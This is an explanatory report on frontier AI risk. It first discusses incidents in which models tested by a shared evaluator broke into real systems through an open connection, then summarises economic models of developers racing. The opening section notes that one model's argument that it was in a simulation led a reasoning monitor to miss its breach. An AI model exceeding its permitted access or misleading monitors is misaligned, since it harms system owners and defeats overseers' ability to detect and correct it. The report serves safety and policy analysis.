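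Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. That is compatible with blaming the models too, because a breach required both an open connection and a model willing to use it. Let $c$ be the chance that the shared test environment is open in a given year, and $q$ the chance that a developer's model then breaks into a real system. Each developer's risk is

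$$P(\text{one particular developer has a breach}) = cq$$

and, if the models' conduct is otherwise independent,

$$P(\text{two particular developers both have one}) = cq^2$$

Suppose $c$ is 10% and $q$ is 50%. Each developer then has a 5% risk of a breach, and the chance that both have one is 2.5%, ten times what it would be if the breaches were independent. If the contractor halves $c$, the joint risk falls by half, to 1.25%. If both developers halve $q$ instead, it falls to about 0.6%, because both models would have to misbehave. Halving $q$ would help less if the models tend to misbehave in the same situations, which is plausible given the evidence on shared errors and shared alignment methods. Closing a network connection is also much easier than changing how a model behaves.

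Monitoring also differed between organisations. Anthropic was the only one of the four developers to find its Irregular incidents itself, though months late. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on the fourth day of its test and contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic later checked whether its newer monitors would have caught its own incidents. One type, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's argument that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion.

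### Relying on a few outside evaluators

Irregular also helped test OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has spent years evaluating models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Much of the outside evidence about rival developers' models therefore comes from the same few organisations.

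The Irregular incidents show that a fault at a shared evaluator can cause accidents at several developers. They also make undetected errors in Irregular's test results more plausible, though they do not show that any results were wrong. For months, neither Irregular nor its clients noticed that a basic assumption of the tests was false. A less visible fault, such as tasks that failed to bring out a dangerous ability, would leave no break-ins to find, so it could skew every client's risk estimate for longer.

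*AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, asks whether an evaluator that discovers a fault three months after testing could tell a client which test runs were affected. It recommends recording the configuration used in every evaluation. Without that record, a developer cannot tell which past results to trust.

Shared evaluators can also be a security risk. METR (2026) reports that outsiders tried to get into its systems twice earlier that year. In one incident, attackers stole a key for running publicly available models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an intruder at an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets could expose all of them at once.

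Sharing a contractor also has advantages. Because Irregular worked for both Anthropic and OpenAI, it could warn OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. If each developer had used a different contractor, a fault at one contractor would probably have affected only one developer, but the others would have learned much less from its discovery. A shared contractor can also compare models under the same conditions. As a compromise, developers could share some tests and have a separate organisation repeat the most important ones with its own tasks and equipment.

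Since the summer, the developers and governments have mostly tried to make outside testing safer. Contractors must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI promised a review of its outside testing, and AISI said it would restrict internet access and monitor its tests in real time, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). On 16 October three U.S. agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents, which The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises. The practices include letting agents connect only to approved addresses and having independent outsiders assess the controls. The document gives general guidance and contains no official finding about what went wrong at Irregular.

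Irregular promised a white paper on safe testing but gave no publication date. Bloomberg's November report mentions a long blog post by Lahav that left out the technical specifics, but no white paper. METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covers the speed of the company's AI development, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from that investigation.

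METR has gained some independence from the companies it evaluates. When it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published (METR, 2026). In October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessors and let METR publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Such terms make it harder for a developer to influence METR's findings, but they do not make its assessments of different companies independent of one another.

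Irregular seems to have kept its clients after the incidents. Its chief technology officer, Omer Nevo, said in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) that the company had lost none of them and that the incidents had strengthened its relationships with them. A day later, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) put the company's value at more than three times the $450 million reported a year earlier. Stricter requirements may make another fault less likely, but as long as the same developers rely on Irregular, one fault could again affect them all.

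## A race among three developers, calculated

The open connection in Irregular's tests endangered four developers without changing how fast any of them worked. Competition can change how fast developers work even when they share no supplier, method or flaw, because each one's speed affects how fast the others want to go. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to calculate the size of this effect in a November 2026 preprint, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

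In Gan's main scenario, three racing developers reach very advanced AI in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If one rule bound all three to the speed that is best for them as a group, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%. The scenario is invented, and Gan does not present these figures as estimates of the real risk.

### Why hazards add and probabilities do not

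Gan measures danger by the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time if none has happened yet. Adding it up over a period gives the cumulative hazard $H$. The probability of at least one catastrophe in that period is

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

A hazard rate of 1% a month for a year gives $H = 0.12$ and a probability of about 11%. The probability is slightly lower than 12% because the later months add to it only if nothing has gone wrong earlier. The two numbers are almost the same at low risks but differ more at high risks, since $H$ can rise above 1, the maximum for a probability.

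Independent hazards add, as noted earlier, because society has to survive every source of danger. According to NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the U.S. standards agency, the survival probabilities of independent parts multiply. For three developers, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is therefore

$$e^{-H_1} \times e^{-H_2} \times e^{-H_3} = e^{-(H_1 + H_2 + H_3)}$$

Medical statisticians use the same rule for patients who could die of several diseases. *Estimation of the adjusted cause‐specific cumulative probability using flexible regression models* (Kipourou, Charvat and colleagues, 2019) explains that the total hazard is the sum of the hazards from each cause, but the probability of dying from one cause depends on all of them. A treatment that prevents heart attacks can raise the number of patients who eventually die of cancer, even if it has no effect on tumours.

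### What each developer chooses

The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer splits its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5%. The developer's only decision, made once, is what share to give capability research.

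At a research share of 50%, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Halving the share to 25% lengthens the period only to about 22 months. Progress slows less than proportionally because every developer's computing power doubles every six months regardless of what it decides, so a slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

Going slower gives safety research more time before each level of capability. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts all later hazard to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. But a slower developer also spends longer with each generation of models, any of which might cause a catastrophe while in use. (Gan includes a separate danger from each step up in capability, which does not grow if the step takes longer.)

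For developers at 50% research, one more month of delay removes about 0.108 of cumulative hazard through extra safety knowledge and adds about 0.026 through longer exposure. Gan calls the net reduction the value of a month and gives it as 8.3%, meaning 0.083 of cumulative hazard, not 8.3 percentage points of probability. In the baseline, this value shrinks as developers slow down, because less hazard remains to remove.

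Developers also have two reasons to hurry. They discount future income by 3% a year, or 0.25% a month, and they compete for a commercial prize. If no catastrophe happens, every developer ends up with a business of equal value, and one of them also wins a prize worth three times as much as that business. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by $e^k$, where $k$ measures how sensitive the contest is to arrival time. Gan sets $k$ at 0.075, so a developer that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive together wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive together.

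### What a month of delay costs

Suppose all three developers are moving at the same speed and one of them considers waiting a month. It expects to own its business and has a one-in-three chance of a prize worth three times as much, so its prospects are worth twice as much as the business. Waiting lowers its chance of the prize by about 1.7 percentage points, which lowers the value of its prospects by 5% of the value of the business, or 2.5% of the prospects themselves. Discounting takes off another 0.25%, for a total loss of 2.75%.

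In return, the developer becomes less likely to lose everything. But waiting alone reduces only the hazard from its own systems, which in the baseline is a third of the industry's. If a month of waiting is worth $V$ when all three developers wait, it is worth only $V/3$ when one does. The developer will therefore wait alone only if $V/3$ is at least 2.75%, or $V$ is at least 8.25%.

A catastrophe at any developer would wipe out the value of all three. A developer's restraint therefore protects its rivals' businesses as much as its own, but it has no reason to count their benefit. Gan calls this the hazard externality. (In economics, an externality is an effect on others that a decision-maker does not pay for.)

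For $N$ developers, with monthly discount rate $r$, the condition for waiting is

$$\frac{V}{N} \ge r + \frac{k(N-1)p}{N}$$

where $p$ is the prize as a share of everything the industry would be worth at the end. Here the prize is worth three businesses and the developers own three more, so $p$ is 0.5. Multiplying both sides by $N$ gives

$$V \ge Nr + k(N-1)p$$

The right-hand side is what Gan calls the racing hurdle. Under a common rule, all the developers arrive together, so delay does not change anyone's chance of the prize. The rule also takes account of the hazard it removes at every developer. The condition is then only

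$$V \ge r$$

The hurdle for a racing developer is about 8.3%, made up of 0.25% for discounting, 0.50% for the hazard externality and 7.5% for the contest. Under the common rule the hurdle is 0.25%, so a racing developer requires 33 times as much safety in exchange for a month's delay.

The common rule is the one that would be best for the three companies. Gan does not count customers, who would wait longer for better models, or anyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe. A rule written for the public could set a faster or slower pace.

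### How much the race matters

The table shows Gan's main results. The first row is mostly an input, because the scenario assumes that three developers racing at 50% research take 18 months and run a 75% risk.

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
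| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt. Progress continues in the model only because computing power keeps doubling. After 69 months it has doubled more than eleven times, so 0.06% of it is over three times the computing power a racing developer uses for research at the start. The result assumes that companies would keep buying chips at this rate for nearly six years while using almost none of them for research. The common rule with a 12-month limit is less demanding and still lowers the risk from 75% to 47%.

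Adding developers raises each one's hurdle, from 5.0% with two to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. With four or five, every developer puts all the computing power it can into research and none into serving customers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry among more firms increases the danger. However, it divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms, whereas Gan gives each new developer its own.

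### More safety work, less restraint

A regulator might require more safety research without limiting speed. Gan tests this by raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%. Racing developers respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, the most the requirement allows, and the risk falls only from 75% to about 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be about 4%.

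Developers speed up because safety work makes speed less dangerous. Gan finds the same response when safety research becomes more productive instead. If the research yields 25% more knowledge, the risk at the original speed falls from 75% to 63%, but developers then speed up and the risk settles at 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tries, the extra speed cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. Safety work still helps in every case, but less than it would if developers kept to their original speed. By the same reasoning, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on audits that six companies signed in September 2026, to lower risk without slowing the race.

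Restraint by a single developer also achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the others slow from 50% to 35%, and the total risk falls to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Most of the fall to 57% occurs because the restrained developer's own hazard almost disappears. If the rivals had ignored its decision and stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%.

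Gan shows that when one developer slows down slightly, its rivals do the same only if the prize is worth more than $N(N-2)$ businesses. If it is worth less, they speed up. The baseline, with three developers and a prize worth three businesses, is exactly on the boundary. A joint pledge would also be unstable, because once everyone has slowed to 0.06%, a further month of delay is worth only 0.25%, while each developer's hurdle is still about 8.3%.

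### Publishing every finding at once

Apart from a common rule, Gan identifies one arrangement that would slow developers to the same pace, in which all of them publish every capability finding immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, because they would all be working from the same findings, so developers would no longer gain an advantage in the race by moving faster.

Publication also removes the hazard externality. With separate frontiers, a developer that does more research gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival. With a shared frontier, its extra research brings everyone's arrival forward, but only by a third as much, because it supplies only a third of the research, and the hazard also rises by a third as much. The developer therefore compares the industry's full hazard with its own discounting, the same comparison used to set a common rule. If the contest disappeared but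 the frontiers stayed separate, developers would settle at 0.33% research. With immediate publication, the average falls to 0.06%.

Gan lists several ways real publication would fall short. A developer that delays publication keeps its head start until it publishes, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again. Published findings would also reach foreign competitors, whom the model omits. Gan takes the danger to be misalignment, so the calculation also leaves out people who might misuse what the developers publish.

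Publishing findings is different from revealing how advanced each developer is. *Information Hazards in AI Races* shows that information about rivals' capabilities can lower the risk if developers learn they are too far apart to compete, or raise it if they learn they are close. Under Gan's arrangement, no developer can be ahead of another.

### What this does to risk shares

Suppose a regulator wants to divide the 75% among the three racing developers. Each has a cumulative hazard of 0.46, and the three hazards add up to 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 75%. A cumulative hazard of 0.46 on its own corresponds to a probability of 37%, and three times 37% is 111%. Boole's inequality still holds, since 75% is below 111%, but an upper limit above 100% is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%.

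The 37% is each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe if its rivals pose no danger but it keeps racing at the same speed. As *Methods of competing risks analysis of end-stage renal disease and mortality* explains for patients with diabetes, a survival figure calculated from one cause's hazard describes a world in which all the other risks have been removed. In the race, the rivals do pose a danger and one of them may cause a catastrophe first, so the chance that the first catastrophe starts at a particular developer is only 25%.

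These 25% figures add up to 75%, but they are not the right shares, because a developer could exceed its share if its competitors became safer. If the two rivals became perfectly safe and the third developer changed nothing, its figure would rise from 25% to 37%.

Budgeting cumulative hazard instead of probability would solve this part of the problem. Each developer would get a share of 0.46, the shares would add exactly, and a rival's improvement would not automatically use up anyone else's share.

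Competition changes each developer's own risk, a problem that changing the unit does not solve. If the prize no longer depends on speed, each developer's cumulative hazard falls from 0.46 to about 0.04, and its own risk falls from 37% to about 4%. Under the common rule, its own risk is about 2%. In all three cases the developer starts with the same models and chips, devotes the same 5% to safety, and faces the same danger from a given model with a given amount of safety knowledge. Only the reward for arriving early, or the developer's freedom to pursue it, differs. An assessor who studied the developer's technology but not its market could not tell whether its risk was 37%, 4% or 2%.

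A rival's decision alone can change a developer's risk. When one developer restrains itself to 0.06% research, the other two each see their own risk fall from 37% to about 34%.

A racing developer therefore has no fixed share that a regulator could measure once and enforce, but the regulator could impose one. If it limited each developer's cumulative hazard to 0.02, all three would have to cut research to about 0.06%, because the model includes no other way to become safer. The total risk would then be 6%. Such a limit is the common rule expressed in a different unit. It works because it binds every developer at once, though each would still gain by breaking it.

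### How much depends on the assumptions

The main inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. To illustrate a system of risk caps, the paper supposes that three companies would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could lower this chance to about 40%. It stresses that these numbers are highly uncertain and offers them "for the sake of example". Gan used the 40% to work out how much safety research reduces the hazard, so it affects the value of a month and everything that follows from that value.

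Gan assumed the division of computing power, with 45% left for customers in the baseline. Gan's companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reports that, according to one developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, leaving at most 27% for them. A different research share would not change the main results if racing developers still took 18 months and ran a 75% risk.

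The weight given to the contest is a bigger weakness. Nobody has measured how much a month's head start improves a developer's chance of commercial leadership. Gan chose $k$ so that three racing developers would pick a 50% research share. At that share, the value of a month is 8.3%. Discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75 percentage points of this, and Gan attributes the remaining 7.5 to the contest. The baseline is therefore not evidence that commercial rivalry is this strong. If the contest were half as sensitive to arrival time, the takeoff period would last 29 months and the risk would be 49%. If it were twice as sensitive, developers would race at the 95% limit and the risk would be 81%.

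The calculation shows that if the danger is as great as the scenario assumes and developers know it, impatience and the hazard externality are too weak to explain such a fast race. A prize could explain it, but developers might also race because they think the danger is much smaller. According to Gan, if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality alone push developers past 50% research, so the model can explain the race without a prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those surveys did not ask about a race at full speed, for which the estimates would probably be higher. Still, a company whose managers believed such figures would behave much like a racing developer in the model, and weakening the contest would do little to slow it down.

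How much of the danger comes from the contest also depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If developers instead first count the full hazard from their own research but still compete for the prize, the risk falls to 33%, which closes 61% of the gap, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39%. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. The two forces multiply each other, because a developer that counts only a third of the hazard has three times as strong an incentive to speed up for any private reward. This is why the shares for removing each force first, 91% and 61%, add up to more than 100%, as in the earlier example of the fifth developer.

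Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% risk at full speed. The racing hurdle is then about 7 times the common rule's hurdle, instead of 33 times, and the contest's average weight falls to 44%. Each developer's own risk is about 9% when racing and between 3% and 4% without the contest. Removing the contest still more than halves a developer's risk with the same technology, although the reduction is smaller than in the main scenario.

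A shorter takeoff period makes delay less attractive, because the same danger falls within fewer months and each extra month of exposure adds more risk. Below about 13 months, no value of $k$ leads developers to settle on 50% research. If Gan keeps $k$ at 0.075, the developers race at the 95% limit.

In Gan's baseline, each of $N$ developers accounts for $1/N$ of the industry's hazard at a given speed, so when a fourth joins, the other three each become a quarter less dangerous unless they speed up. Gan chose this rule to isolate how competition changes incentives, so the rise from 53% with two developers to 75% with three does not measure the danger that a real entrant would add. Gan also tries keeping each developer's hazard fixed at a given speed. The hurdle then peaks at three developers and falls slightly beyond that, so individual developers may race less hard as more join. The total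 risk still rises with each addition from one developer to five.

Finally, the model adds the hazards together because it treats the danger at each developer as separate. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?* lists two assumptions behind this kind of calculation: the parts fail independently, and the whole system fails when the first part does. Gan's definition of catastrophe satisfies the second assumption, since one failure destroys every developer's business. The first is doubtful because the companies' models make similar mistakes and their alignment methods may share weaknesses.

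If the total risk is 75% and the three developers are equally dangerous, each one's own risk is 37% if their failures are independent and 75% if they can only fail together. Dependence would also give a developer less reason to slow down alone. If its rivals' systems probably share its own systems' flaws, slowing down prevents few catastrophes, but the developer gives up as much chance of the prize as it would if failures were independent.

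## When rivals race and when they hold back

In Gan's calculation, competition makes every developer more dangerous. In other models, this interaction differs in size and even in sign. In some, rivals that can watch one another slow down together, and greater danger helps them do so. In others, even an enormous danger deters nobody. None of these models is based on measurements of real developers, so their results are determined by their assumptions.

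### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), which most later modelling papers cite, describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability $1-s$, whatever precautions the other teams took.

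Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e=0$ a team does not care who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All $n$ teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning in a rival's place is worth $se$ to it. But in the cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by $\varepsilon$. Gain and loss balance when

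$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety, if this formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A higher $\mu$ raises it, because cutting corners helps less when capability matters more.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this with a race in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which every team knows the capabilities of all the teams. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas.

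| Enmity and weight of capability | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e=1$, $\mu=2$ | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| $e=1$, $\mu=2$ | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| $e=0.5$, $\mu=0.5$ | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| $e=0.5$, $\mu=0.5$ | 5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| $e=0.5$, $\mu=5$ | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| $e=0.5$, $\mu=5$ | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

In this model, teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, never run a higher risk than teams that know their own or everyone's. When teams know everyone's capability, the strongest team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.2 over bitter rivals, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of catastrophe. But teams that know only their own capability can run a higher risk than teams that know everyone's. This happens when enmity is mild and capability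 counts for little.

More teams usually mean more risk, with one exception. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones cut corners. If capability also matters a lot, a larger field makes a weak winner less likely, so the risk in the last two rows falls from 3% to 1%.

Only one team can win, so at most one can cause a disaster, and the teams' individual risks add up exactly to the total. These risks are still a poor guide to what each team contributes. With five ignorant teams, $e=1$ and $\mu=2$, each team has a 12% chance of winning and causing a disaster, for a total of 60%. With four teams, each has a 12.5% chance, for a total of 50%. Adding the fifth team leads every team to build a more dangerous system, and the other teams' individual risks fall only because they win less often.

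### Speed, safety and the size of the industry

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first. Safety work makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises the danger because each firm then puts a larger share of its resources into speed, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

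The economists also find a critical market size above which a firm can expect to lose, rather than gain, from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Firms still race above that size. According to Dziuda, they do so because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

An example shows how racing can be rational. Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which each of two developers would lose 200. If there is no catastrophe, the developer that built it first gains 100 and the other gains nothing. A developer that builds the technology first can expect $0.5 \times 100 - 0.5 \times 200$, or −50. If its rival builds it first, the developer can expect −100. Each developer therefore prefers to be first, although both would be better off if neither built it.

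More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the danger depends on the number of competitors. When there are few, firms can put some of the extra resources into safety, and the outcome may improve. When the industry is above the critical size, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. A limit on computing power might therefore reduce the danger in a crowded industry but increase it in one with few firms.

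Another competitor can also lower the risk. The economists find that a public project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to take more care. One firm that credibly commits to going slower can have a similar effect on its rivals, but in Gan's model, rivals might respond to one developer's restraint by speeding up.

### A catastrophe that cancels out

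If each developer in the example lost 2,000 in the catastrophe instead of 200, building first would be worth −950 and coming second −1,000. Being first would still be better by 50, because the loss from the catastrophe appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) derives this result for two rivals deciding when to deploy a technology of uncertain and changing value. Uncertainty is normally a reason to wait, because a player who waits avoids the losses from a mistaken deployment. But waiting offers no such protection if a rival's mistake ruins both players. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it the "suicide region". This region grows with the severity of the catastrophe, because the decision to deploy stays the same while its expected result gets worse. Tan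 also concludes that a smaller disaster would not serve as a warning, because the prize for coming first would remain.

Two measures could eliminate the region. One is to make the developer who deploys liable for the total loss to both, which is twice what each suffers. Tan concedes that nobody could enforce this penalty after an existential catastrophe and relies on it to deter deployment beforehand. The other is to share the prize. In the example, dividing it equally would leave each developer with −75 whoever went first, so neither would have a reason to hurry.

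The cancellation depends on the rival going ahead regardless. If the rival would wait provided the developer did too, the developer would be choosing between −50 for building and zero for waiting, so it would wait. Its choice would then depend on the size of the catastrophe. If the harm were 20, building first would be worth 40 and the developer would go ahead, but it would hold back if the harm were above 100. Tan describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint similarly becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference between the two models to timing. Abraham and colleagues consider players who have not yet started to race, whereas Tan's players are already racing and each assumes the other will accelerate.

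That is an assumption about how developers behave, and Tan's mathematics does not establish it. Whether a large shared danger restrains developers depends on whether each expects its own restraint to change what the other does.

### When danger makes developers hold back

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two developers who continually adjust their speed in response to each other. Speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. There is no risk as long as the more advanced developer stays at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard rate is positive and may grow with the distance. A pause doesn't remove the hazard immediately, because existing models stay above the threshold until it catches up.

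In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ with its own progress and shrink at rate $\beta$ with its rival's, where $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, where both developers always go at full speed, with pacing. Under pacing, developers that are level at the threshold advance together at speed $g$. If one is behind, it races to close the gap, and the leader chooses when to pause and let it catch up.

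In the simplest case the hazard is a constant $\lambda$ anywhere above the threshold. Suppose that full speed raises a developer's own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Two developers at the threshold that race together instead of pacing together gain the growth from half a unit of extra speed each, which is half of 20% minus half of 10%, or 5% a year. In return they accept the hazard. Racing together is better for both if

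$$\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha - \beta)$$

which is 5% a year here. Below this level pacing cannot last, because either developer can secure the racing payoff by speeding up alone.

A leader whose rival will race whatever happens faces a different comparison. The rival's progress hurts it in any case, so by slowing to the safe speed it gives up half of its own 20%. A spell of restraint is worth this sacrifice only if

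$$\lambda > (1-g)\alpha$$

or 10% a year. That leaves three ranges:

- Below 5%, only racing is an equilibrium, meaning a pattern of conduct that neither developer can improve on by changing its own part alone.
- From 5% to 10%, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 10%, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

If the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace $\lambda$ with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing as valuable as it is under the growing hazard, and the same limits apply.

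Between 5% and 10%, both developers would do better if both paced, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this range, a leader slows until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. Two industries with the same technology, profits and danger could therefore face very different risks because their developers expected different things of each other.

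Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If the threshold advanced at 80% of full speed, the two limits in the example would fall to 2% and 4%, because racing would offer less extra growth. Better safety research had the opposite effect in Gan's model, because it made speed less dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety progress raises the highest speed that carries no danger, and the threshold rises at the same rate whatever the developers spend on safety.

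Developers may race even when the hazard is high. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader races forever even under the pacing strategy, because a pause would give up a long period of growth while the risk continued. Restraint also depends on the developers knowing the hazard. If it were 12% a year but both believed it was 3%, they would race. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, but note that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers cared about the harm to everyone else.

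### What a developer that is behind adds to the risk

The hazard in this model depends only on the more advanced developer. Suppose that each unit above the threshold adds 2 percentage points to the annual hazard, and that the leader is three units above and its rival two. Assessing each developer alone gives 6% and 4%, for a sum of 10%, but the true hazard is 6%. Removing the rival would leave it at 6%, and removing the leader would lower it to 4%, so the leader adds 2 percentage points to the hazard and the rival adds nothing. Neither the separate assessments nor these added amounts sum to 6%, even though the developers share no data, supplier or flaw.

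The rival can still matter a great deal through its effect on the leader. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model of two developers for whom stopping is permanent. The danger comes from advancing the technology and ends when both have stopped. In one example, developers compete for shares of a growing market while the hazard rises as the technology advances. With one set of values from the paper's range, a developer whose rival never advanced would stop after about 1.9 units of time, when the hazard has reached 0.43 per unit. Two developers who stay level could go on until 3.5, when it is 0.80. The second developer adds no hazard of its own, but its presence can nearly double the hazard at which development stops.

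A regulator who divided this risk according to each developer's direct hazard would assign the trailing developer a share of zero and overlook the pressure it creates. The assumption that only the leader is dangerous may also be wrong. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) argue that a loser's misaligned system could do great harm as well. They model total safety as a weighted average of the winner's and loser's precautions. For plausible weights, the risk rises as the loser's weight increases, partly because developers with little capability take fewer precautions and partly because each developer can rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own.

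### Should developers see each other's progress?

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another's capabilities, but Fudenberg and Koh find that developers need to see one another to hold back. Three differences in their assumptions explain most of this conflict.

Whether rivals race depends partly on how much a small lead is worth. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, the slightest advantage guarantees victory, so two teams that learn they are nearly level have a strong incentive to cut corners. In Emery and colleagues' model, luck also affects who wins. When luck matters more, cutting corners improves a developer's chances less, and developers that know how their capabilities compare take more precautions unless they are very close. Those that know only their own capability keep taking risks, because any rival might be close. Public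 knowledge of capabilities is then often safer, and the danger that Armstrong and colleagues found remains only where small leads are decisive.

The models also differ in whether developers can respond to each other. Teams in the older model choose their safety level once, so a team that takes more care cannot expect its rivals to follow. In Fudenberg and Koh's stopping game, a developer that stops can count on its rival to react immediately. Once the technology is dangerous enough, a developer left to advance alone would rather stop than continue. Its rival knows this, so it can stop first and expect the other to follow.

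This reasoning fails if a developer is slow to learn that its rival has stopped. In the meantime it keeps advancing, so the rival falls behind and the danger continues. With long enough delays, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. With short delays, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to do so only after confirming that the other has.

The September model gives a similar result for capabilities that a company hides until it deploys them. A developer that secretly abandons the common pace can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the earlier example with a constant hazard, if developers discount future profits at 12% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing survives a detection lag of up to about three years when the hazard is 6% a year and about eleven years when it is 8%. Just above the 5% limit, pacing survives almost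 no lag, and above the upper limit it can survive any lag. If every rate were ten times higher, these lags would be ten times shorter, and the three-year lag would become less than four months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag.

The third difference is what developers learn about their rivals. Developers have a reason to hurry when they learn that a rival is close behind, and a reason to slow down when they learn that it has slowed down. Armstrong and colleagues study what happens when developers know how capable their rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly study what happens when they know what their rivals are doing. In practice one disclosure may reveal both, but an evaluator could in principle confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without publishing how capable its unreleased models are.

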